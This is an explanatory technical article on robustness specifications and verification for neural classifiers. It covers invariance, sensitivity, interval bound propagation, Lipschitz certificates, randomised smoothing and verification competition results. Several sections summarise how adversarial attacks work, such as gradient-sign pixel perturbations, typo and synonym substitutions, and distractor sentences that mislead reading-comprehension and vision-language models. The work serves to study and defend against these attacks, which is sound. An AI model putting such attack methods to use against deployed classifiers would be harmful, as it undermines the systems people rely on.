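# Invariance and sufficiency as robustness specifications for machine learning classifiers

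## Classifiers and the specifications they are checked against

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. An image classifier might label a photograph "panda" or "school bus", and a text classifier might label a film review "positive" or "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with constants set by training on labelled examples. A classifier is robust if it behaves properly on altered inputs as well as on the originals. The proper behaviour depends on the alteration, as two well-documented failures show.

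The older one concerns images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and altered them by amounts a viewer can hardly see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the output of a newer network, GoogLeNet, by changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Recent models still fail in this way. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports a model whose answer changed from "a military tank" to "an ambulance" on an image that looks the same to the eye. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe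 an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Models differ a good deal in how easily they are fooled. In the tank study, attempts to force a chosen wrong answer succeeded more than 45% of the time on one small model at the larger alterations, and about 2% of the time on another.

A text classifier can become more confident in a prediction after some of the evidence for it is removed. In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, give the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Their classifier gave entailment a probability of 86.4%, which rose to 91.9% when they deleted words from the premise.

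Researchers call the image failure over-sensitivity, meaning that the prediction changes even though the correct label has not. The text failure is under-sensitivity, where the prediction stays the same, or its probability stays the same or rises, even though content needed for that prediction has been changed or removed.

### From features to a prediction

A classifier's features are the numbers it takes as input. For an image, these are usually the brightness values of the pixels; for text, each word becomes a list of numbers. The network computes one number per class from the features, called the class score or logit, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

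The softmax formula turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the first score drops to 1.5 and the others don't change, the classifier still predicts the first class, but its probability falls to about 55%. Because a prediction can stay the same while its probability changes substantially, a requirement on the prediction is different from a requirement on the probability.

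In this literature, "confidence" means the probability that a classifier assigns to its own prediction. It need not match how often the prediction is right. With C classes, confidence is at least 1/C because the probabilities sum to one. When there are only two classes, a single score is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other.

### Specifications and test accuracy

A specification is a precise statement about a model's outputs that must hold for every input in a stated set. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, write the general form as a question: for all x′ in Ω(x), does f(x′) satisfy P? Here x is the original input, f is the network, Ω(x) is the set of altered inputs under consideration (the perturbation set), and P is the property that the output must have. To demand an unchanged prediction, P says that the score of the original class c stays above every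 other score:

f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every class i other than c.

For the image failure, Ω(x) might contain every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some small amount ε. For the text failure, Ω(x) might contain every version of the sentence that deletion can produce, and P might be the condition that the probability of the original prediction has not gone up.

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct predictions on labelled examples kept out of training. Test accuracy is an average over a sample, whereas a specification is a claim about every member of a set, most of which is not in the sample. These sets are large. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. Deleting any combination of words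 from a sentence of n words gives 2^n versions, counting the original. That is 1,024 versions for the ten-word sentence about the boy with the toy and about a trillion for a forty-word sentence.

Size alone would not matter if violations were common, because a test set would then contain some. The digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that violations are rare but close to almost every input. One of their networks misclassified only 1.54% of test images. Distortions designed for that network, averaging 0.065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of a larger size, 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained this by analogy with the rational numbers. A number picked at random is almost surely irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Violations may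 likewise be too improbable to turn up in a test set and still lie next to virtually every test case.

Test accuracy also misses under-sensitivity, but for a different reason. A classifier can score well by relying on shortcuts, cues that happen to accompany the right label in the training data and also in the test data, because both come from the same source. Welbl and colleagues state that accuracy does not reflect the problem. Satisfying a specification is not evidence of accuracy either. A useless classifier that returned the same class with the same probability for every input would satisfy both of the example specifications above.

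### Attacks and verifiers

One way to check a specification is to search for a violation, and a procedure that does this is called an attack. Szegedy and colleagues treated the search as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest change that makes the network output a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues found a method that needs much less computation. It works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. On a simple classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25.

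One successful attack refutes a "for all" statement, but a failed attack doesn't prove it, since a better search might have succeeded. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of a passage and asked models the original question about it. Across sixteen models, the average score (F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer) fell from 75% to 36%. For one of the better models, a randomly chosen distractor lowered the score from 80.0 to 46.9. A more thorough search against the same model, which tried up to five distractors from the same pool and kept the most damaging, lowered it to 34.2.

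Verification instead aims to prove that no violation exists anywhere in the set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition. Each task consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool may report that the specification holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. If it reports a violation, it must produce the offending input. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero.

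SoundnessBench, one of the benchmarks, shows that an attack can fail even when a violation exists. Its designers planted violations that standard attacks have trouble finding. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then attempts a quick proof, found none of them across 60 tasks. The overall winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, found 45 in the same tasks.

Verifiers come in two kinds. A complete verifier, given enough time, answers every question one way or the other. Typically it splits the problem into cases, tries to settle each case, and splits again where it cannot. Among the competition's tasks were 1,080 specifications for small text classifiers, each demanding one and the same label for every point in a box drawn around several rewordings of a sentence, after another model had turned the rewordings into lists of numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all of them: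 418 held and 662 did not. (Most points in such a box correspond to no actual sentence, so a violation there need not be one that a user could type.)

An incomplete verifier gives up the guarantee of an answer in exchange for speed. It is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it may fail to prove a true specification. The usual method is to compute an enclosure, a simple region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the perturbation set. Interval bound propagation, for instance, carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network layer by layer. If the whole enclosure satisfies the specification, so does the network. If part of it does not, the network may still satisfy the specification, because the enclosure can include outputs the network never produces. For example, if a network computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1, the result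 is always 0, but a method that tracks only the limits of each term gives a range from −1 to 1.

Speed matters because complete verification can be very slow in the worst case. Another of the competition's benchmarks converts logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer, in which an input with a certain output exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A complete verifier that was fast on all such networks would solve every puzzle in this class quickly, and no known method does that. Verification can also be slow in practice. On six image classifiers trained with the aim of making proofs possible, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 specifications undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those for the worst classifier.

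The word "conservative" is confusing here because it has two senses, and Welbl and colleagues use both. A conservative requirement is kept weak so that it does not forbid correct behaviour. Theirs forbids the probability from rising after deletion but does not require it to fall. A conservative verifier withholds a certificate when it cannot prove that the requirement is met, as every incomplete verifier does. The weak requirement makes it easier for an input to pass, while the conservative verifier makes it harder. Where a study combines the two, an input without a certificate may violate the requirement, or may meet it without the verifier being able to prove it.

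Many verifiers assume the network uses exact arithmetic, but the computer running it rounds at every step, so a proof about a case very close to the boundary may not hold in all software. Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Some errors would be hard to catch. On 200 specifications for two small image transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and the tenth-placed tool answered "holds" on all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known violations, and the rules accept "holds" unless some tool produces a counterexample, so the scores don't show whether the 77 additional answers are correct.

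Those transformers had at most 76,000 parameters (the values learned in training), while the models behind current chat systems have billions. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the specifications for that network, though some of them allowed only a single pixel to change.

### The labelling oracle

Ideally, a classifier gives the correct label to every input that has one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formalises this by assuming a labelling oracle O, an idealised function that maps each input x to its correct label, one of C classes, or to ⊥, the "garbage class", if it has none. In digit recognition, O labels a clear 3 as 3, a sloppy 3 unlike anything in the training data also as 3, and a picture of static as ⊥. In the broadest sense,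 an adversarial example is any input built so that the classifier's output f(x) differs from O(x).

Nobody can check a classifier directly against this definition, because nobody can write O down. A program that computed O would already be the perfect classifier. Practical specifications replace O with an assumption about it. For images, the assumption is that a change smaller than ε never alters the correct label; for deletion, it is that removing words never strengthens the case for the original answer. Each specification is only as good as its assumption. When researchers need the oracle's labels, they ask people. Tramèr and colleagues showed altered digits to human labellers and counted the correct label as changed if at least about 70% of them agreed on a new one.

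The answer "no label" matters most when content has been removed from the input. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". A reading-comprehension model gave the same correct answer as before, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A person who sees only "did" has no question to answer, so the oracle would return ⊥. An ordinary classifier has no such output and must assign one of its classes to every input. The closest it can come to abstaining is to give every class equal probability.

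### A toy classifier

A classifier small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. It has three yes/no features, a, b and c, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its score is

2a + b + c − 1.5,

and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero and the negative class otherwise. A higher score means a higher probability for the positive class. The input to explain and to alter is (1,1,1), for which the score is 2 + 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the prediction is positive. Only eight inputs exist, so anyone can verify a specification for this classifier by listing the cases.

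## Insensitivity to small changes in the input

The usual specification against over-sensitivity is local invariance. It takes an input x and a distance ε, and requires the classifier f to give every input within that distance the same prediction as x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls any ε for which this holds a radius of x. A radius means little unless the distance d is specified. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature, so every pixel may change by ε at once. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which allows one large change or many tiny ones. The Hamming distance, or ℓ0, counts the features that differ and ignores the size of each difference.

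Verifiers usually work with the margin, which is the score of the predicted class c minus the highest score among the other classes. The prediction is unchanged wherever the margin is positive, so the verifier only has to find the margin's minimum within distance ε of x.

A stricter version replaces the predicted class c with the correct label y, so it fails wherever the classifier gets x itself wrong. Plain invariance can still hold there, but Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the classifier stays wrong nearby. Researchers therefore summarise a classifier by its verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved the specification. Attack-tested accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a given attack finds no error. The true share of inputs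 that meet the specification lies between the two. Both figures assume that the correct label stays the same within ε of x, which is not always true.

The toy classifier has yes/no features, so Hamming distance is the natural choice. At (1,1,1) the classifier's score is 2.5. Flipping a lowers the score to 0.5, and flipping b or c lowers it to 1.5, so the prediction stays positive after any one flip. Flipping both a and b lowers the score to −0.5, which makes the prediction negative. Flipping both b and c leaves the score at 0.5, but one pair of flips that changes the prediction is enough to violate the specification. The classifier is therefore invariant at (1,1,1) for ε = 1 but not for ε = 2.

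### Small edits to a text

Specifications for text list the permitted replacements or limit the number of edits, because words are discrete and can't change slightly the way a pixel can change by a hundredth of its range.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives each word a list of up to eight similar words and requires the correct label for every combination of replacements. In a film review, "films" might become "movies" while "made" becomes "delivered". Replacements that would make the text much less probable under a language model are excluded. Even with such short lists, the median review in IMDB, a standard collection, has 10^31 permitted versions.

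*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the number of replacements instead. The classifier must keep the correct label under up to δ synonym swaps, or up to δ typos that each replace a character with one next to it on the keyboard. With three typos, the sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 versions, which a computer can check one by one. The sentence with the most versions in the same test set has 1,436,026.

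These specifications compare only texts of the same length. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, also applies to texts of different lengths, because it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) counts edits to single characters and requires the margin of the correct label to stay positive for every text within k edits of the input. By contrast, *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying language models used as classifiers, gives its radius as a number of changed words in a text of fixed length, so its guarantee does not cover the insertion of even one word.

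### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces the enumeration of altered inputs with a calculation on ranges. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let the margin be the second unit minus the first minus 0.7. The original input is (1.0, 0.5) and ε is 0.1 in ℓ∞ distance, so x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. The calculation has three steps:

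1. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The sum x1 + x2 is at least 1.3 and at most 1.7.
2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them as they are.
3. The margin is at least 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.7.

The same two rules are enough for larger networks. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit uses the reverse. For ReLU, the output limits are the function's values at the two input limits.

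The verifier cannot certify the input because the range [−0.1, 0.7] includes negative values, even though the specification is true. Both hidden units are positive throughout the region, so the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.7 = 2·x2 − 0.7, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. A margin of −0.1 would require x1 to be 0.9 in one unit and 1.1 in the other. The intervals allow this because they don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same x1.

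If the verifier splits the range of x1 into three equal parts and treats each separately, the lower limit of the margin rises to about 0.03 in every part, which proves the specification. Without splitting, the method certifies this input only for ε below 0.075, although the prediction holds for any ε below 0.15.

### Training a network to be provable

In a deep network such losses accumulate from layer to layer, and for a network with ordinary training the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Certified training deals with this by changing the network. At each training step, the program computes the limits of every class score and assembles the worst case they allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and all other classes at their upper limits. It then penalises mistakes on these worst-case scores as well as on the real ones:

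loss = κ · (error on the real scores) + (1 − κ) · (error on the worst-case scores).

Starting with the full penalty makes training difficult. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues gradually lower κ from 1 to 0.25, and Jia and colleagues also start with very narrow input ranges and widen them.

For text, the inputs to this calculation are the vectors that represent the words. For each word, Jia and colleagues use the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and all its permitted replacements. This suits a specification that lets every word change at once, but the box would be far too large for one that allows at most three typos. For that case, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues take the region spanned by all versions of the sentence with a single typo and enlarge it threefold around the original sentence.

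Their results on short film-review sentences with up to three typos show what attacks can miss. The last column comes from trying every permitted combination of typos.

| Training method | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after trying all typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On attacked examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

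Training on attacked examples made the classifier more robust to that attack but did little against other changes. For example, the exhaustive search found that changing "seen" to "sern" reversed a prediction that the attack had failed to change. Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points and almost closed the gap between accuracy under attack and accuracy in the exhaustive search. The gaps were much smaller for synonym swaps (76.5% under attack against 74.6% in the exhaustive search), probably because there are far fewer permitted versions to search. In the larger space of Jia and colleagues, accuracy under attack on IMDB reviews was 75% with certified training and 8% with ordinary training. These figures date from 2019 and are for small networks.

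### One number for the whole network

Bounding how fast the margin can fall as the input moves also gives a radius. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If the margin is m at x and has Lipschitz constant K, the prediction cannot change within a distance of m/K from x. In the small network above, the margin at the original input is 0.3 and K is 2 for ℓ∞ distance, so this method gives a radius of 0.15, which equals the true value.

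For a large network nobody knows K exactly. A cheap upper bound comes from multiplying the constants of the layers. In the example these are 2 and 2, so the bound is 4 and the radius falls to 0.075, no better than interval propagation. The usual remedy is to build every layer with a constant of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. The product then stays at 1 however many layers there are. For ℓ2 distance and a network whose scores have Lipschitz constant L, Brau and colleagues give the radius as

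(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

One ordinary run of the network gives every value in this formula. Even with a known constant, a network with tiny margins gets correct but useless certificates, so training must also increase the margins.

This method needs a separate version for insertions and deletions in text. Interval propagation requires an input of fixed length, and if any character may replace any other at any position, the resulting box contains every text of that length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead compute the most that one character edit can change the margin of a convolutional network (one that slides the same small filter along the text). Dividing the margin by this maximum and rounding down gives the number of edits that are guaranteed not to change the prediction.

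### Smoothing by random noise

Randomised smoothing leaves the network as it is and certifies a new classifier built around it. The new classifier makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the class with the most votes. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class, p_B the probability for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed prediction stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

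R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With two classes, the formula reduces to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5, a 99% vote gives a radius of 1.16 and an 80% vote gives 0.42.

Moving x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the vote can change only at a limited rate. For two classes and a given vote at x, the leading class loses votes fastest when the boundary between them is flat. If that boundary lies at distance R from x, the leading class gets a share Φ(R/σ) of the votes, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Moving x towards the boundary by s reduces the share to Φ((R − s)/σ), which stays above one half until s reaches R.

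The method works for any network, including those too large for other verifiers, but each prediction requires many runs, and sampling only estimates the vote. The program therefore replaces p_A with a cautious lower estimate and p_B with a cautious upper one, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 95% or 99.9%.

For text, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, replace the noise with random deletion. Their program deletes each word with probability p, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over thousands of repetitions. Let μ be a lower bound on the leading class's share and μ′ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The certificate against deletions follows from a short argument. Suppose that someone removes r particular words from the text. When the program processes the full text, it happens to delete all r of those words with probability p^r, and in those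 cases the remaining words follow the same distribution as if the words had never been there. The leading class therefore has at least a share (μ − 1 + p^r)/p^r on the shortened text, and the runner-up has at most μ′/p^r. The leading class stays ahead for every r up to

r = log_p(1 − μ + μ′), rounded down.

For any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions the guarantee is weaker:

r = log_p(1 − (μ − μ′)/2), rounded down.

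With p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and μ′ = 0.05, the classifier is guaranteed to keep its prediction after up to 21 word deletions, but if the edits can be of any kind, the guarantee covers only up to 5. If the text has 21 words or fewer, the deletion guarantee implies that the classifier makes the same prediction for the empty text.

The direction of the edits is easy to get wrong. Huang, Marchant and colleagues list the deletion formula given here under insertions because they assume the attacker has already edited an unknown original into the text at hand, so deleting any words the attacker inserted recovers the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states this duality in general form, and *AdaptDel* (2025), a later method that also smooths by deletion, notes that edit distance is no longer symmetric when it allows deletions without insertions or insertions without deletions.

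In tests on five text collections, the median radius for arbitrary edits ranged from 2 words for film reviews and short news items to 8 for long news articles. For spam detection and one of the fake-news collections it was 6, which is the most the formula can give at the deletion rate used there (p = 0.9), even if the vote is unanimous. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, with the largest drop on film reviews.

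### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended the Lipschitz method for images to networks with up to two billion parameters. It keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and moves information across the image by shifting parts of it, which preserves distances exactly. The table gives its highest verified accuracies at ε = 36/255, where ε is an ℓ2 distance and pixel values range from 0 to 1. The remaining columns are for the same networks.

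| Dataset | Unaltered images | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

For the two CIFAR datasets, which consist of very small photographs, the training data also included artificial images. A separate ImageNet network, trained for a larger radius, reached 22.4% at ε = 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of the same general type. Training for the larger radius lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points, to 41.0%.

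These radii are small. An ℓ2 distance of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 steps, but if the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, each value moves by about two-thirds of a step. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on GoogLeNet moved pixels by up to one step each. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by one step gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, which is outside even the ε = 1 guarantee.

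The results also do not carry over to the networks behind current chat systems, which are transformers. Transformers are built around an operation called attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Researchers have modified attention to give it a finite constant, but so far they have used this mainly to stabilise training.

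Text classifiers are further behind. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the best network of Abad Rocamora and colleagues classified 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly. After one character edit, its attack-tested accuracy was 62.2%, and trying every possible edit gave 62.07%. The verifier could prove an accuracy of only 38.8%, so it failed to certify more than a third of the texts on which the network was robust. At two edits, the attack-tested accuracy was 46.5% and the verified accuracy 13.9%, and exhaustive checking took too long to establish the true figure. Fake-news detection was much easier. On 50 long articles, one network had an attack-tested accuracy of 79.3% at two edits and a verified accuracy of 75.3%.

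The method is attractive because it is fast, taking about a hundredth of a second per news item, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive checking of a single edit. But the Lipschitz constraint lowers accuracy considerably. On a set of film-review sentences, the same kind of network scored 66.6% with the constraint and 87.2% without it, though none of the unconstrained network's predictions were verified.

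### Why no classifier can be invariant everywhere

All these figures concern particular test inputs. Global invariance would require any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same prediction. In a connected space of inputs, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces, only a constant classifier can satisfy this, however small ε is. Any input predicted as class A can be linked to any input predicted as class B by a chain of inputs, each less than ε from the next. The prediction must change between two neighbors in the chain, and those two inputs violate the requirement. Discrete inputs present the same problem once ε allows a change to one feature. Of the eight inputs of the toy classifier, (1,1,1) is the only one whose prediction stays the same whichever single feature is flipped.

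Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, also use this argument against local invariance. They train a classifier with one feature on five points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. It learns a boundary at about 0.695. The classifier is invariant at every training point for any ε below 0.005, but at the boundary it is not invariant for any ε. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that researchers who prove invariance at sampled inputs are always wrong to declare the classifier robust, because invariance always fails at some input outside the sample. They name the verification competition as a target of this criticism, and they call certification futile if it means a guarantee at every input.

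This is a fair objection to calling a whole network robust, but it applies much less to what verifiers prove. A proof that the prediction is constant within ε of a certain photograph holds regardless of how the network behaves elsewhere, and a verified accuracy of 70% describes only performance on a test set. A radius computed from the margin shrinks to zero as the input approaches the decision boundary, so the guarantee remains correct there.

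It is harder to extend such proofs to inputs that nobody has checked. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) observes that the largest ℓ∞ radii in the competition are usually below 0.2. In its example with handwritten digits, the closest of 6,000 training images of the digit 1 to a particular 1 is 0.53 away, but there is a misclassified image at 0.2. A ball around the first image that was large enough to include the second would also include the misclassified image, so it could not be verified. The paper proposes describing a class by which hidden units are active instead of by distance from an example. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) adds that test results carry over to later inputs only if those inputs resemble the test set, and that spammers and malware authors can deliberately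 produce inputs that don't.

One reply to the impossibility argument is that many inputs never occur. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply, but appeals to a probability distribution over inputs don't persuade them, because researchers must estimate the distribution from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and an improbable input is still possible. They are more open to explicit rules that exclude impossible inputs, but leave the matter to future work. Such rules can make global invariance achievable. In their own example, if no input could fall between 0.4 and 0.7, any two permitted inputs less than 0.3 apart would get the same class, because steps that small could not cross the gap between the classes.

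A classifier can also create a gap between classes by refusing to answer near the decision boundary. It then never assigns different classes to two inputs within ε of each other, though it may classify one and refuse the other. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) tests this approach on CIFAR-10. With a known Lipschitz constant, the detector provably rejected all successful adversarial images within the permitted distance, but it also rejected 10.5% of unaltered images at ε = 0.1 and 31.5% at ε = 0.3.

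Chen and colleagues still set requirements that must hold for all inputs, but they choose weaker ones. One is monotonicity, which means that the classifier must rate a web page as more suspicious the more background processes it runs, all else being equal. Another says that if the classifier is highly confident that an input is malicious, changing features that cost an attacker almost nothing to change must not make the classifier label it harmless. The boundary argument does not rule out either requirement, since monotonicity allows the prediction to change in one direction and the confidence rule does not apply to inputs near the boundary. A detector of Twitter spam accounts that satisfied five such requirements at once caught 5.4% fewer spam accounts and raised 0.1% more false alarms than an unconstrained one.

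The walking argument shows only that bad inputs exist, and they might be very rare. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that they are the great majority, counting all possible images equally. For images of n by n pixels, it calls a class interesting if the class contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. (At most one class can be too big to qualify.) For any c above zero, less than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every change of up to cn + 2 pixels. For n = 224, changing at most 366 of the 50,176 pixels is enough to change the label of more than 99% of the images in the class.

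The proof uses an isoperimetric theorem, which relates the size of a set to the size of its border. Two images are linked if they differ in exactly one pixel, and the core of a class is the set of images more than cn + 2 links away from every other class. All images within cn + 2 links of the core must therefore belong to the class. In a space with so many dimensions, adding all images within that distance to a small set multiplies its size by more than e^(2c²)/2. The enlarged set must still fit inside the class, so the core can only be a tiny part of the class. Dai and Gifford also show that the limit is nearly the best possible, because a classifier that compares the total brightness of all pixels with a threshold comes within a constant factor of it.

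The theorem restricts current work less than the paper's title suggests. Almost all possible images look like static, so a result that holds for most images in a class need not hold for photographs, which are a tiny fraction of it. The paper's distances are also larger than those current networks are certified for. For 8-bit colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, another of its bounds puts more than 99% of an interesting class within an ℓ2 distance of about 6.3 of an image with a different label, while the ImageNet network of Hu and colleagues is certified at ε = 1 for fewer than a quarter of test images. For CIFAR-sized images the bound is about 3.7, compared with certified distances of around 0.4.

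Dai and Gifford point out that their theorem also applies to people. A person who labels images is a classifier, and would leave random static unlabelled. The labelled images then form an interesting class, and small changes can make most of them meaningless or make noise meaningful. As an example, Dai and Gifford draw a parachute in thin lines over a photograph and over random static. The drawing alters few pixels, and a viewer recognises it in both images. They argue that a vision system that matched human judgement should respond to it too.

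## Small changes that should alter the prediction

In text, changing a name or a date often changes the correct answer. Jia and Liang give the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which share most of their words but state different facts. They call a model overly stable if it treats such sentences as equivalent. An overly sensitive model instead treats sentences with the same meaning as different.

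Jia and Liang's distracting sentences exploit overstability. One model correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the model answered "Jeff Dean". Jia and Liang attribute the error to overstability, even though the changed answer looks like over-sensitivity, because the model failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. People rarely made this mistake, and their score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the passage contained a randomly chosen distractor.

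In image classification, this weakness is usually called excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to ignore small changes were more prone to it than ordinary networks, so training against over-sensitivity can make under-sensitivity worse.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

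Tramèr and colleagues define both failures using an input x that the classifier f labels correctly and an altered input x* within distance ε of x.

- x* is a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- x* is an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but the labelling oracle O puts x* in a different class from x.

The first definition relies on the usual assumption that no change of size ε alters the correct label. If this is true, there are no invariance adversarial examples within ε, and the two failures occur at separate distances. The second definition refers to the oracle directly, so people have to label x*.

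Without the distance limit, the second definition would be trivial to satisfy, because any 3 that the classifier already mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered 8. The definition also excludes inputs that the oracle assigns to the garbage class ⊥, so erasing a digit does not count.

### Why a fixed radius fails

The local invariance specification uses one distance measure and one radius for every input. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a specification cannot prevent both failures. Their argument has four steps:

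1. For an input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class.
2. The distance disagrees with the oracle around x. That is, some input x1 with the same correct label as x is further from x than the nearest input x2 with a different label.
3. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the specification does not cover x1, and the classifier may still get x1 wrong.
4. If ε is at least ε*(x), the specification covers x2 and requires the wrong label there.

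Only the second step is an empirical claim, and it is hard to dispute for images. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by 19 in ℓ2 distance. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch clearly visible.

Suppose that the correct label for the toy classifier's inputs depends only on a, and is positive when a is 1. The input (0,1,1) is at a Hamming distance of 1 from (1,1,1) but should be labeled negative, while (1,0,0) is at a distance of 2 and should be labeled positive. The toy classifier is invariant at (1,1,1) for ε = 1, so it wrongly labels (0,1,1) positive, as does every classifier that meets this specification and labels (1,1,1) correctly. With ε below 1, the specification covers only (1,1,1) itself and permits an error at (1,0,0).

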